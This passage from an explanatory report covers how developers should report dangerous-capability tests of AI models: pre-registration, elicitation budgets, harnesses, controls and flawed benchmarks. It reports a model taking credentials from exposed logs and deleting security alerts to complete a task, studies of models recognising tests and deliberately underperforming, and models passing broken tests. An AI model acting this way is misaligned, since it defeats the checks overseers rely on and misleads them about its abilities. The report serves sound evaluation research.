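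A high score wouldn't strictly settle the question either, because the threshold concerns guiding an untrained person through a whole hospital break-in, and the model worked alone with Harrow's tools. Harrow could still promise to strengthen its safeguards if the model scores 30 or more, without waiting for the volunteers. The card should then make clear that such a score is a trigger for safeguards and doesn't establish that the model has reached the threshold.

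### Moving a test after the result

The volunteer trial never ran, so somebody at Harrow will suggest basing the decision on the practice-computer results instead. Harrow can make that change, but it has to disclose the original lane, the new lane, the reason for the change, and which results it had already seen. Otherwise readers will assume the new lane was the plan from the start.

Choosing the deciding test after seeing the results is dangerous even when everyone is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five tests has a 20% chance of giving a falsely reassuring result. If Harrow names the deciding test beforehand, the chance of false reassurance is 20%. If it chooses afterwards, the chance that at least one test gives a falsely reassuring result is 67%, assuming the tests err independently (1 − 0.8⁵).

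Giving a test less weight after seeing its result can do the same damage. A team might notice that the questions are unrealistic only after a model scores worryingly high. The team may well be right, but it probably wouldn't have looked as hard at the questions if the score had been low.

The usual remedy in science is pre-registration, or recording how one will interpret the results before seeing them. Under STREAM, a developer must at least say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered its interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer sends its rule to the British and American government institutes before testing. The model moves up a risk tier if it meets three of five conditions, such as beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks or raising novices'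 success by 30 percentage points.

As written, the criterion seems to give a developer full credit for saying that it registered nothing. The admission is useful to readers, who can then discount the conclusion, but full credit gives the developer little reason to register anything next time.

### Risk levels and precaution

A developer assigns a test to a lane before running it. Risk levels, such as OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1, classify the model, and developers usually assign them after seeing results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed models at a high risk level even though no test had settled whether the models belonged there.

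OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as removing the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that did severe harm in these ways and found that each had required advanced exploits, end-to-end automation and consistency. It therefore used three benchmarks: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on a simulated network, and repeated attacks on flawed web applications. The card says each benchmark is limited, because the puzzles follow scripted paths, the simulated network has no defenders to interrupt the attack, and flaws in web applications matter less than flaws in operating systems.

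Because of these limits, OpenAI calls excelling on all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for High cybersecurity capability. Earlier models had failed at least one, and OpenAI stated that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

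With that wording, the company claims that it can no longer rule out the capability based on its tests, and that it will apply the matching safeguards. It doesn't claim that the model can automate a serious attack, or even that it probably can. The same card includes some evidence that it can't. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security lab, gave it.

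The card's text also leaves out the pass marks. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, but the two models scored 87% and 90% on its consistency benchmark. Without the pass mark, a reader can't tell whether that three-point gap decided the result.

The distinction between treating a model as High and finding that it is High was lost almost at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune had just quoted the company's admission that it lacked definitive evidence, yet it explained his post as a statement of how capable OpenAI believes the model is. A developer can make this confusion less likely by writing "treated as" in every summary and announcement as well as in the card.

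In the same card, OpenAI says it "can rule out High" for AI self-improvement, where High means the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. Claiming that a model lacks this ability requires much stronger evidence than saying "cannot rule out". One of OpenAI's two tests resembles ordinary engineering work on the company's own code. The other consists of 20 research problems that each delayed a team for more than a day. A capable engineer working alone might fail many of those problems, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a model is less able than such an engineer.

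OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra moved from precaution to a finding in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the level above High. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. OpenAI based its 7 August statement on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, which sounds firmer but still asserts only a possibility.

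The claim changed on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met the threshold. It cited much more direct evidence. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also found flaws in a hardened operating system that let an ordinary user take full control. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

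This claim is about what the model can do with the right tools and access. An ordinary customer may not be able to get it to do the same, and OpenAI notes that its benchmark results reflect a special access programme for defenders. The definition also refers to "many" hardened systems, but the two expert-led examples cover only one browser and one operating system. The examples aren't weak, but readers have to trust that the claim holds for other systems.

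Anthropic uses both precautionary wording and a finding for Claude Opus 5.5. It released the model "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", which concern known weapons. It had used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 5 in July. With this wording, Anthropic commits to safeguards without stating a finding.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 does not reach the CB-2 threshold. This is a finding about the model that further testing could prove wrong. It doesn't mean that the model needs no extra care in this area. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than Opus 5 had, and these also limit biology research that could do good as well as harm. The finding also doesn't indicate how close the model came to the threshold. Anthropic was more informative about Mythos 5 in June, when it called the same negative conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

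A drawback of precautionary labels is that a developer can rely on one indefinitely. As early as 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous level of biological help from the model. Once the safeguards are on, the company gains little from an expensive trial to find out whether the model needs them. But others still need the answer. For example, a government deciding whether to tighten the rules on DNA orders needs to know whether models help novices, and it can't learn that from one company's filter settings. A developer that writes "treated as" should therefore also state what evidence would settle the question and whether it plans to collect any.

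### When a test breaks

Committing in advance to what a test can show is hard because designers may discover problems with the test only while running it. While testing GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated networks, OpenAI found that the model had obtained passwords and keys from logs that the designers had left exposed. In one scenario, the model was supposed to find a flaw in a server's encryption, but it read the password from the logs instead. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model found the intended flaw. In another scenario, the model was supposed to avoid setting off security alerts, but it set them off, deleted them using a key from a log, and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that gap too, the model tried similar workarounds and failed.

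The card counts the encryption scenario as a pass and the alerts scenario as a failure, for a total of 12 out of 15, or 80%. If the company had changed nothing after the first attempts, the total would have been 13, or 87%. The higher figure is reasonable, since a real intruder who deleted the alerts would have avoided detection. Readers can calculate either figure because OpenAI describes what happened.

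Developers sometimes have to replace a whole test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. The company built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Nobody could have registered a rule-in score for a test that didn't exist yet, so a policy of using only registered tests would have left OpenAI with the suspect benchmark or none. A replacement like this should count as exploratory or supporting evidence until the developer has set score ranges for its next run.

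Thresholds can also change. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its safety framework, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old text concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To reach the threshold under the new text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new version reads as harder to meet, although Anthropic calls it a clarification, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. A card that reports a model as below CB-2 should name the framework version used.

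Advance commitments are still worth making. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change a registered interpretation when new facts emerge, as long as it discloses the change. Readers need the original result next to the revised one, with the date of the change and the reason for it. The developer should also ask whether it would have made the same change if the score had come out the other way.

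A developer should be free to add safeguards based on evidence it hadn't planned to collect, as OpenAI did in August, when it announced its conclusion about Astra the morning after reaching it. Before it removes safeguards based on such evidence, it should run a new test with the score ranges fixed beforehand. This rule deliberately favours adding safeguards over removing them, because a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. It needn't bias the findings, which the developer can still report as they came out.

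## Reporting the model version, the safeguards and the elicitation

Harrow's rule-out score doesn't show which version of the model Harrow tested, what that version refused to do, or how hard the engineers tried to elicit its best performance. A reader needs to know all three before relying on the score.

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) sets three criteria for reporting the model version, safeguards and elicitation. In the table below, fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and evaluators count them to limit how much computing a model may use.

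| | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any is identical to the released model, and whether each had full, reduced or minimal safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the released model's; otherwise the minimum is enough |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether testers tried to get round them or used a model modified to refuse less | How hard the testers tried to get round them, or why they didn't try; where refusals affected the result, how much |
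| Methods | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, which tools and scaffolding it had, and any fine-tuning | The same in detail, with the fine-tuning data, the way testers designed the prompts (with examples if possible), the time or token limits, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness |

### Which copy of the model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and two checkpoints with the same name can perform very differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, first found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated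 networks from start to finish. Both checkpoints are called "Mythos Preview", so a reader given only the name would assume that one of the results was a mistake.

A card should therefore label each checkpoint and state next to every result which one produced it. If the developer didn't test the released model, it should estimate how that model differs from the one it tested. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method for this and accept rough ones. The developer can run both versions on a benchmark where neither gets a perfect score, or describe the training between them. Suppose Harrow tested a checkpoint from three weeks before release, and the final model scores 5 points higher on an ordinary coding benchmark. Readers would then know that the 6 break-ins are probably a slight underestimate.

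Scores for older models need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those published when the models launched. A reader comparing two cards can therefore find different scores for the same model that are both correct.

### Safeguards and refusals

On most tests, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. Suppose Harrow gives its 200-question quiz to the version it plans to sell, and the model gets 96 right and 44 wrong, and refuses 60. Harrow could report 48% if it counts refusals as wrong answers, or 69% if it leaves them out.

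Neither figure measures what the model knows. It might know all 60 of the missing answers or none of them, so it could be able to answer anywhere from 96 to 156 questions correctly. The 140 questions it did answer are a poor guide to the rest, because those it refused are probably the most dangerous on the quiz. If Harrow prints all three counts, readers can work out the range. An average refusal rate for the whole card would hide it, since refusals tend to cluster in the tests that matter most.

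Harrow avoided most of this problem by testing a helpful-only version, which got 142 right. But training a model to stop refusing can also make it worse at the task. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1 card, in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Testing only the version without safeguards would have understated what the model could do. The helpful-only version may also come from an earlier checkpoint, as it did for Anthropic's September card, and so may lack some of the released model's skill.

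Checking whether the helpful-only version has lost skill takes fairly little work. Harrow can give both versions a set of questions that neither refuses, such as how to configure a firewall, and publish both scores. If the helpful-only version does clearly worse, Harrow should warn readers that its dangerous-capability scores may be too low. Harrow should also count that version's refusals, because helpful-only models still refuse some requests.

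Some developers instead keep the safeguards on and try to get past them with adversarial prompts. The card should then state how much effort they put in, because "we attempted to bypass safeguards" could describe one engineer's work for an afternoon or a team's work for weeks. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a red team spends 240 hours over six weeks developing its techniques, then another 12 hours on a test where the model kept refusing.

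### Two descriptions of the same test

OpenAI introduces the capability tests in its GPT-5.4 card by saying that it "tested a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It adds that the results are a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more capability. This is true of almost any test of any model, so it works as an introduction only if the details follow under each test.

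Harrow's first draft has no details to follow:

> We evaluated Harrow-2 on a suite of realistic cybersecurity challenges using state-of-the-art elicitation, including custom scaffolding, tool use and extensive prompt optimisation. We reduced safeguards where appropriate. Further elicitation could improve performance.

A reader can infer that the model had some tools and scaffolding, but can't tell which version Harrow tested, whether this test was one of the "appropriate" ones, or how much time "extensive" means. If the score is low, the reader can't tell whether the model is weak or Harrow did too little to elicit its capabilities. The paragraph would probably score no points on any of STREAM's three criteria.

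An adequate version is longer, though not by much:

> We tested a helpful-only version of Harrow-2 built from the 3 May checkpoint. The released model is the 24 May checkpoint, which scores 5 points higher on our coding benchmark. No content filters were active. The model had one attempt at each of 40 practice computers, with a command line, a Python interpreter and standard scanning tools, in a harness we wrote for this test. When the conversation grew too long for the model to read, the harness deleted the oldest messages. We allowed 2 million tokens and four hours per computer, at temperature 1. The harness crashed on 14 computers before the model entered a command. On the other 26, the model broke into 6, refused to continue on 2, ran out of tokens on 9 and gave up on 9. Two engineers spent 30 hours on the prompts, using five other computers; the final prompt is in the appendix. We did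 not fine-tune the model on hacking or allow more tokens or attempts.

Readers can see from this that the model gave up on only 9 computers. The other 25 failures came from crashes, refusals and the token limit, and nobody knows how those runs would have ended. If the model had succeeded on all of them, it would have scored 31, which is above Harrow's rule-in score of 30. That is very unlikely, but readers of the first draft couldn't know it was possible. Readers can also see that 30 hours is a modest effort and that a patient criminal could put in more, though nothing in the paragraph would help him do it.

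### A harness setting worth 37 points

An easily overlooked setting, such as deleting the oldest messages, can change a score more than a new generation of model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It scores models on how efficiently they solve the games compared with people. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both results on the same day.

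According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation gets long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why this matters so much. It described how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the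 output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in finding the harness at fault, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

Astra's two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% came from maximum effort and the 99.9% from the "high" setting, two steps lower. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

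The 62.7% score is suited to comparisons between companies, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. OpenAI uses those features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and recommends them to outside developers, so the higher score is closer to what paying customers, who could include criminals, would get. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous skill, a developer that ruled the skill out based on the Standard harness score could have been badly wrong.

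People almost immediately began comparing scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. That comparison showed a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness alone was about 55. The other 37 came from changing the harness. OpenAI had opened its launch announcement with the 99.9% score without naming the harness in that passage. A developer should name the harness next to the score every time, since people will quote the score without the rest of the card.

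### Bigger budgets and different scaffolds

Astra's result covers one model on one benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues ran a broader controlled study for AISI. They tested six Claude and GPT models on five benchmarks with the same scaffold, and raised the token limit to between 5 and 30 million per run. The harness summarised long conversations, and the model could submit more than one answer. The researchers ran every task ten times, five with a message telling the model whether its answer was correct and five without.

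Raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points to scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, although only 12 problems were used and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on two software benchmarks rose by about 1 point or less, probably because testers already give models generous budgets on them. Scores on a medical benchmark also barely changed, even though its usual budget is only 16,000 tokens.

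So readers can't correct a low-budget score by adding 12 points. They need to see scores at several budgets on the test in question.

The larger budget also helped more when the model learned whether its answers were right, raising its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 without that feedback. A card should disclose whether the model received feedback, because some attackers get it much sooner than others. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether the attempt worked, while someone following a model's plan for making a pathogen may not find out for weeks.

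A tight token budget misleads most in tests of hacking. All ten models that AISI ran on 71 short hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI's other simulated network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, and Harrow allowed only 2 million.

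Newer models also make better use of a large budget than older ones. If Harrow tests Harrow-3 next year under the same 2-million limit, the comparison will probably understate the progress.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the prediction failed.

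The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete. The study is good evidence that scaffolding matters a lot, but weaker evidence of how much. Starace's conclusion about Opus also depends heavily on whether crashes count as failures.

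### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always try another prompt, so they need some reason to stop. Appendix 3.2 of the European Code of Practice gives them targets. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and minimise under-elicitation. The methods must also match the capabilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model.

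For Harrow these targets conflict. The extortionist in its threat model has no training and little money. He won't write his own harness or spend two months refining prompts. Harrow could reasonably test the model with free tools and a budget he could afford, and the result would be better evidence of what he could do with the model than a score obtained by six specialists.

A test that matches the misuser's resources can become outdated, because those resources will change. If someone posts a good harness online, he doesn't have to build one. As tokens get cheaper, he may soon be able to afford a run that only a company can afford today. If a developer has published the model's weights, outsiders can keep improving the model for years, and McCaslin and colleagues expect them to. Harrow runs its test once, in May, but people may still be using the model long afterwards.

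How hard Harrow should try to elicit a capability depends on what it wants to claim. To claim that the model can't do something, it should look for the upper limit of what the model can do, because a single better method would disprove the claim. To claim that an untrained person could break into a hospital with the model's help, it should test the model using the means that person would have. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish between results at high budgets, which indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, and results at low budgets, which indicate how accessible the capability is.

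Taken literally, this standard would forbid every negative finding, because nobody ever reaches the upper limit. But a developer can show that it got close. Suppose Harrow ran the test at 500,000, 2 million and 10 million tokens. Scores of 3, 6 and 11 would mean that the model was still improving and that 11 is only a lower bound. Scores of 6, 6 and 6 would suggest that more tokens don't help, at least in that harness. McFadyen and colleagues warn that flat scores can also come from a time limit or poor handling of long conversations, so Harrow should also vary the harness before it concludes that the model has plateaued. AISI is trying to turn this into a rule by working out the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks.

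The card should also name the methods that the developer didn't try, although STREAM doesn't require this. A general warning that other methods might work better isn't enough. Harrow should write that it didn't fine-tune the model on hacking because it ran out of time, and that outsiders can't do this while the weights stay private. Readers could then see that the lack of fine-tuning matters less than the token limit, which anyone can exceed by paying for more tokens.

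AISI's account of its first Mythos Preview tests is a good example. The institute gave the budget (100 million tokens), reported that performance was still rising at that limit, and said it expected further gains with a larger budget. It also explained that the model failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment.

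### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Better prompts and bigger budgets reveal a model's skill only if the model uses that skill. A model that recognises a test might deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also use that knowledge to cheat and score above its ability.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They measured how reliably a model rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' product lines scored highest. These scores depended on elicitation. A fixed set of questions understated some models'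 ability by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the questions separately for each model.

That experiment shows what models can do when asked directly. To find out whether models think about being tested without a prompt to do so, developers usually read the reasoning they write before answering. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose written remarks about being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite a 2026 study in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason this way during training aimed purely at capabilities, so the behaviour can appear without training on safety tests. They treat counts of written remarks as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

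It is much less clear how far recognition changes what models do. Li and colleagues report that altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed models' behaviour on safety tests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is in a test has little effect on its behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. These findings are compatible if a model's written remark is a poor guide to its internal processing. Most of this research concerns behaviour such as deception, and it may not carry over to whether models hold back on a hacking test.

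*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested. A developer that receives such an answer should publish it. If the system card leaves out the evaluator, readers will assume that nobody outside the company tested the model.

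Sandbagging is hard to detect even for people who are looking for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests, and asked another team to find them. After up to 160 hours of reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internals, the testers judged one model correctly and wrongly accused all three ordinary models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

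Training the underperforming models on a single correct answer from the test restored their full performance. Some ordinary models also improved, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. But a developer doesn't need to know whether it was in order to learn what the model can do. It can report the higher score, along with the training that produced it.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, with reservations. They had built in the underperformance themselves, they used a single base model, and only one team did the testing. Deliberate underperformance that researchers had not built in might be harder to correct. The method also suits tests with clear right answers better than open-ended ones.

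A card should separate what the developer checked, what it found and what it still doesn't know. AISI, for example, reads transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and reports that "to the best of our knowledge" no model has cheated without being caught.

Harrow could write that two engineers read the transcripts of all 26 working runs. In 4 of them, the model wrote that the computer looked like an exercise. It broke into the computer in 1 of those 4 runs and in 5 of the other 22, a similar rate, but 4 runs are too few to show much. The engineers saw no sign of deliberate failure. The model may have recognised the exercise in other runs without writing so, and training it on worked examples, which Harrow didn't do, might have brought out more skill. Harrow would probably prefer to write "We found no evidence of sandbagging", but that would be true even if nobody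 had looked.

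## Reporting controls, baselines and checks on the tests themselves

The harness crashed on 14 practice computers, so better prompts could not have helped Harrow-2 on those. A faulty test can produce the same low score as a weak model. To tell which one caused the score, developers have to run the test on something whose ability they already know.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a run that ought to succeed. Harrow could have written a script with a working attack for each of the 40 computers and run it through the harness under the same time limit and scoring as the model. The script should have scored 40 but would probably have scored 26, and Harrow would have found the fault before spending anything on testing the model.

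A skilled person or a model already known to have the capability can also act as a positive control, and can show that a capable solver could find the way into each computer from the instructions alone. A script can't show this because its author already knew the way in. It shows only that each computer can be broken into and that the scoring software detects the break-in. The students who broke into 18 computers don't settle the question either, because they worked on ordinary laptops and never used the harness.

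A negative control is a run that ought to fail. Harrow could repair the flaw on every computer and run both the script and the model again. If the scoring software records a break-in on a repaired computer, something other than hacking earns the point. For example, a file that anyone can read may contain the secret phrase that proves a break-in. A weak model or a program that does nothing can also serve as a negative control.

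On a quiz, the simplest negative control is guessing. If each of Harrow's 200 questions has four possible answers, guessing gets about 50 right. A more demanding control shows the model the four answers without the question. If the model still gets 84 right, the wording of the answers must reveal some of the correct ones, a weakness of multiple-choice tests that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. Harrow-2's score of 142 is less impressive when compared with 84 instead of 50.

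Before relying on a battery's results, a developer qualifies the battery by running both kinds of control on each test and checking the environment, the answer key, the grading, and whether the model has already seen the answers. STREAM covers many of these checks. Its criterion closest to a control run requires a developer to report results from alternative testing conditions, such as a run without certain tools, or state that it did no such runs.

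In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor, Black and colleagues, the two models that underperformed on purpose were in effect positive controls, and the three ordinary models were negative controls. The testers falsely accused the ordinary models of sandbagging, so an accusation against a real model would have been very weak evidence.

### Detection rates and false positives

Two rates measure how well a battery works. The detection rate is the share of capable models that the battery identifies as capable. The false-positive rate is the share of incapable models that it identifies as capable.

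Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability before anyone tests it. Out of 200 such models, 100 have the capability and 100 don't. A set of tests with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate misses 40 of the capable models and correctly clears 95 of the others. Of these 135 negative results, 40 are wrong, so a model that tests negative still has about a 30% chance of having the capability (40 ÷ 135). If the tests detect 95% of capable models with the same false-positive rate, they miss only 5, and the chance falls to 5% (5 ÷ 100).

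False positives weaken a positive result in the same way. If a battery with 95% detection and a 5% false-positive rate tests 100 capable and 100 incapable models, 95 capable models and 5 incapable ones test positive, so a positive result is right 95% of the time. If the false-positive rate is 30%, 30 incapable models test positive, and the figure drops to 76% (95 ÷ 125).

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Chance the model is capable after a negative result | Chance the model is capable after a positive result |
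|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 30% | 92% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 95% | 30% | 7% | 76% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 30% barely weakens a negative result as evidence that a model lacks a capability. Developers should therefore put most of their effort into positive controls when they want to rule a capability out, and more into negative controls when they want to establish one.

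The starting probability also matters. If the previous model came close to the threshold, Harrow might start 90% sure that the new one exceeds it. A negative result from the battery with 60% detection would then leave a 79% chance that the model is capable, so Harrow would have learned very little.

Developers seldom know their detection rate, and a single successful control doesn't reveal it. If the true rate were only 60%, one capable solver would pass 60% of the time, five different capable solvers would all pass about 8% of the time, and ten would all pass less than 1% of the time. The card should say how many controls the developer ran and how different they were, since running one script ten times tests only one solver. Few developers will have ten models known to be dangerous, but they can still report the two or three controls they ran and say that the detection rate is a judgement.

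### Faults in the environment

In an agentic test, the environment is everything the model works in: the computers, network, tools and files. Faults in the environment are common. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, government bodies from several countries ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. The models ran into virtual machine bugs on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. All of those tasks could still be solved another way, and the testers thought more capable models would probably have found one. A developer could easily miss such bugs, because some models get past them and the average score looks normal.

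UK AISI recommends checking the tasks and transcripts to confirm that every task was solvable, and considering whether to exclude tasks where bugs repeatedly caused failures. Exclusion is reasonable if the developer reports how many tasks it dropped and applies the same rule to tasks the model passed.

The evaluator's copy of the model can also be faulty. Companies that host models sometimes compress them to save money, or configure them wrongly, and either may make the copy weaker than the original. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that outside evaluators first run a few questions and compare the results with published scores. This works as a positive control for the copy. If the developer reports 70% on a public benchmark and the evaluator gets 52%, the evaluator should find out why before testing for dangerous capabilities.

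### Wrong answer keys

SWE-bench is a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source software. A model receives a report and the unfixed code, and writes a fix that must pass hidden tests, most of which come from the original programmers. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently check each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which it used partly to track dangerous capabilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained that OpenAI had to examine the evaluations themselves to avoid underestimating or overestimating a model's performance in important risk categories.

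Even that much checking missed many flaws. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's re-examination of 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified the faults they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, ran only if the model had created a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

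The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it is a share of the problems that were hard for o3, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would have scored about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark, rather than the models, may have caused part of the slowdown. The same flaws mattered much less when models were solving a third of the problems, so developers should recheck a test as scores rise.

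OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of them and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The estimates probably differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with lax tests, which a model can pass with an incomplete fix.

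The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score no more than about 70%, so models must have been passing some of them. Lax tests explain part of this, but the two reviews named them as the main fault in only 4% and 9% of the benchmark's tasks. In other cases, models probably guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

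Overly strict tests lower a battery's detection rate, while lax tests raise its false-positive rate. One benchmark can have both faults, and they may not cancel out. A developer has to check the model's failures to find overly strict tests and its successes to find lax ones. If the developer checks only the failures and deletes the flawed tasks, the model's score will always go up. A higher score errs towards caution in a test for a dangerous capability, but in a coding benchmark it makes the product look better.

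To meet STREAM's minimum for the answer key, a developer must state who made it and what their qualifications were. If the benchmark is public and unmodified, its name and its designers' institution are enough. For full credit, the developer must also state whether anyone checked the key and, where it applies, how the developer handled ambiguous questions. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, two microbiologists write the grading guide, two others check it, and the developer discards the five questions on which they disagree. The SWE-bench audits suggest that developers should also report the date of the last check and the share of questions that a capable solver has answered correctly.

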